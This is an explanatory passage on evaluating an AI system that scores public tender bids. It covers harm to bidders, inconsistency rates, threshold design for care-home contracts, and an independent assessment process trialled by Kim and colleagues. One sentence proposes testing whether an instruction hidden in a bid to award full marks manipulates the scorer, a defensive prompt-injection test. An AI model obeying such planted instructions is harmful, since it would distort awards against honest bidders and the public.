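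### Who loses from a bad ranking?

The most obvious victim is the company that should have won. It loses income, and its employees may lose their jobs. If the contract is for cleaning a hospital, patients who never saw the tender may suffer from the winner's poor work. Taxpayers may pay too much, and the remaining human reviewer may have to defend a decision that the AI influenced.

An overall average can also hide repeated harm to one company. Suppose a small company bids for 20 contracts a year, and one human reviewer in ten gives low marks to companies with no previous government work. If two reviewers are chosen at random for each bid, about four of the company's 20 bids would get at least one such reviewer. If the AI marks these companies down in the same way, all 20 bids would be affected.

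The inconsistency rate might not show this. If new companies submit 2 per cent of bids and the reviewers disagree about every one, these disagreements add only two percentage points to the rate. The total could still be 2.8 per cent, with most of the disagreements affecting new companies. The agency should therefore report results for new and small companies separately.

It can also create small tests that do have a right answer. Reviewers could remove a compulsory insurance certificate from a good bid and check whether the AI detects the omission, or alter only the company's name and see whether the score changes. They could also hide an instruction to award full marks in a bid, since suppliers write part of the model's input. Lee and colleagues' general template recommends similar tests of stability and manipulation, but the argument in their case study relies mainly on consistency between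 reviewers.

### Changing the type of contract

Suppose the agency now wants to use the system for contracts to run care homes. The bids might describe how staff would support people with dementia, and experienced reviewers could reasonably disagree about which plan is best.

The comparison with human reviewers would fail first, because the 3.0 per cent baseline came from other tenders. The agency would need to test both kinds of pair again, using care contracts. It would also need a new justification for the fixed 5 per cent limit, as these figures show. The first row comes from the study and the other two are invented.

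| Contract | Two people | One AI and one person | No worse than two people? | Below 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 3.0% | 2.8% | Yes | Yes |
| Care homes | 8% | 7% | Yes | No |
| Office supplies | 1% | 4% | No | Yes |

The AI would fail the limit for care homes even though two people would do worse. It would pass for office supplies while making inconsistency four times as common. Limiting the difference between the two kinds of pair would avoid both results. For example, the limit could allow the AI to add no more than half a percentage point to the rate of inconsistency.

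The list of people at risk also changes, because a bad ranking could now put residents in the care of an incompetent provider. Spotting dangerous bids therefore matters more than consistency, so the agency might include some bids with inadequate night staffing and measure how many each pair rejects. The computer scripts and the procedure for comparing reviewers could remain the same. The policy reason for using two human reviewers as the standard might also still apply, unless care contracts normally go to a specialist panel.

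### Bringing in outside assessors

The teams behind both cases had designed the method, the product or both, so they had reason to want their arguments to succeed. Kim and colleagues developed a process for independent assessors and tried it on the two systems mentioned earlier, a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance.

An assessor draws on interviews, documents, data and models from every stage of a project, from the original idea to monitoring. A grid describes four levels of practice, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for how the team worked and what resulted. A team could therefore get a high grade for studying how staff currently do a job and a low one if the AI does it worse. The final report gives the system one of four overall ratings and recommends improvements.

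Two researchers from Kim's team acted as the assessors and held interviews of one to two hours. They wrote the first version of the grid after interviewing people about the document-tagging tool, and revised the interview questions before moving on to the housing tool. This was a reasonable way to develop the process, but it means the first trial partly tested a method designed around the tool being assessed.

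The interviews did reveal problems that belong in a specification. A leader at the private firm said that the business had been eager to show it was doing something with AI, and the team had little evidence that the tagging tool was technically feasible. The firm had therefore chosen the technology before it had a sound purpose for it. In the housing project, a user wanted concrete information about the tool's downstream effects but had no way to get it, so nobody could complete the row on impacts with much confidence.

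The assessors had several difficulties:

- They did not collect data, performance results or documents, so they tested the interviews much more thoroughly than the grades for results.
- People without a technical background struggled with some questions, and one user doubted that their answers had helped.
- Staff had left both projects, and three successive teams had worked on the housing tool. Some people had to recall decisions from long before.
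- Terms such as "harm" and "data" meant different things to people in different fields.

The first problem is the most serious. The lowest of the four overall ratings is for systems the assessor lacked enough access to examine. An assessor who saw no data or performance results might have to give that rating, however helpful the interviews were.

Kim and colleagues also presented the process to six experts in auditing and governance. The experts generally found it comprehensive and easy to learn, but they were judging it from a ten-minute presentation, and the researchers had found them through professional contacts. One thought it too general, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Some warned that assessors might reach inconsistent judgements and that mistakes could be severe for a high-risk system.

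The trials show that outsiders can find real problems by asking structured questions. They do not show whether this process finds more problems than an experienced assessor would without it, or whether its recommendations make systems safer. Kim and colleagues say that finding out would take long-term studies with comparison groups.

They recommend starting early, when people still remember their decisions and changes are cheaper. For the document-tagging tool, an assessor could have asked the intended users what they needed before anyone built it. But companies have to agree to an outside assessment, and one expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with doing so. NHS hospitals can partly address this problem by asking for the manufacturer's safety case report before adopting a product and refusing to buy from a company that won't provide one.
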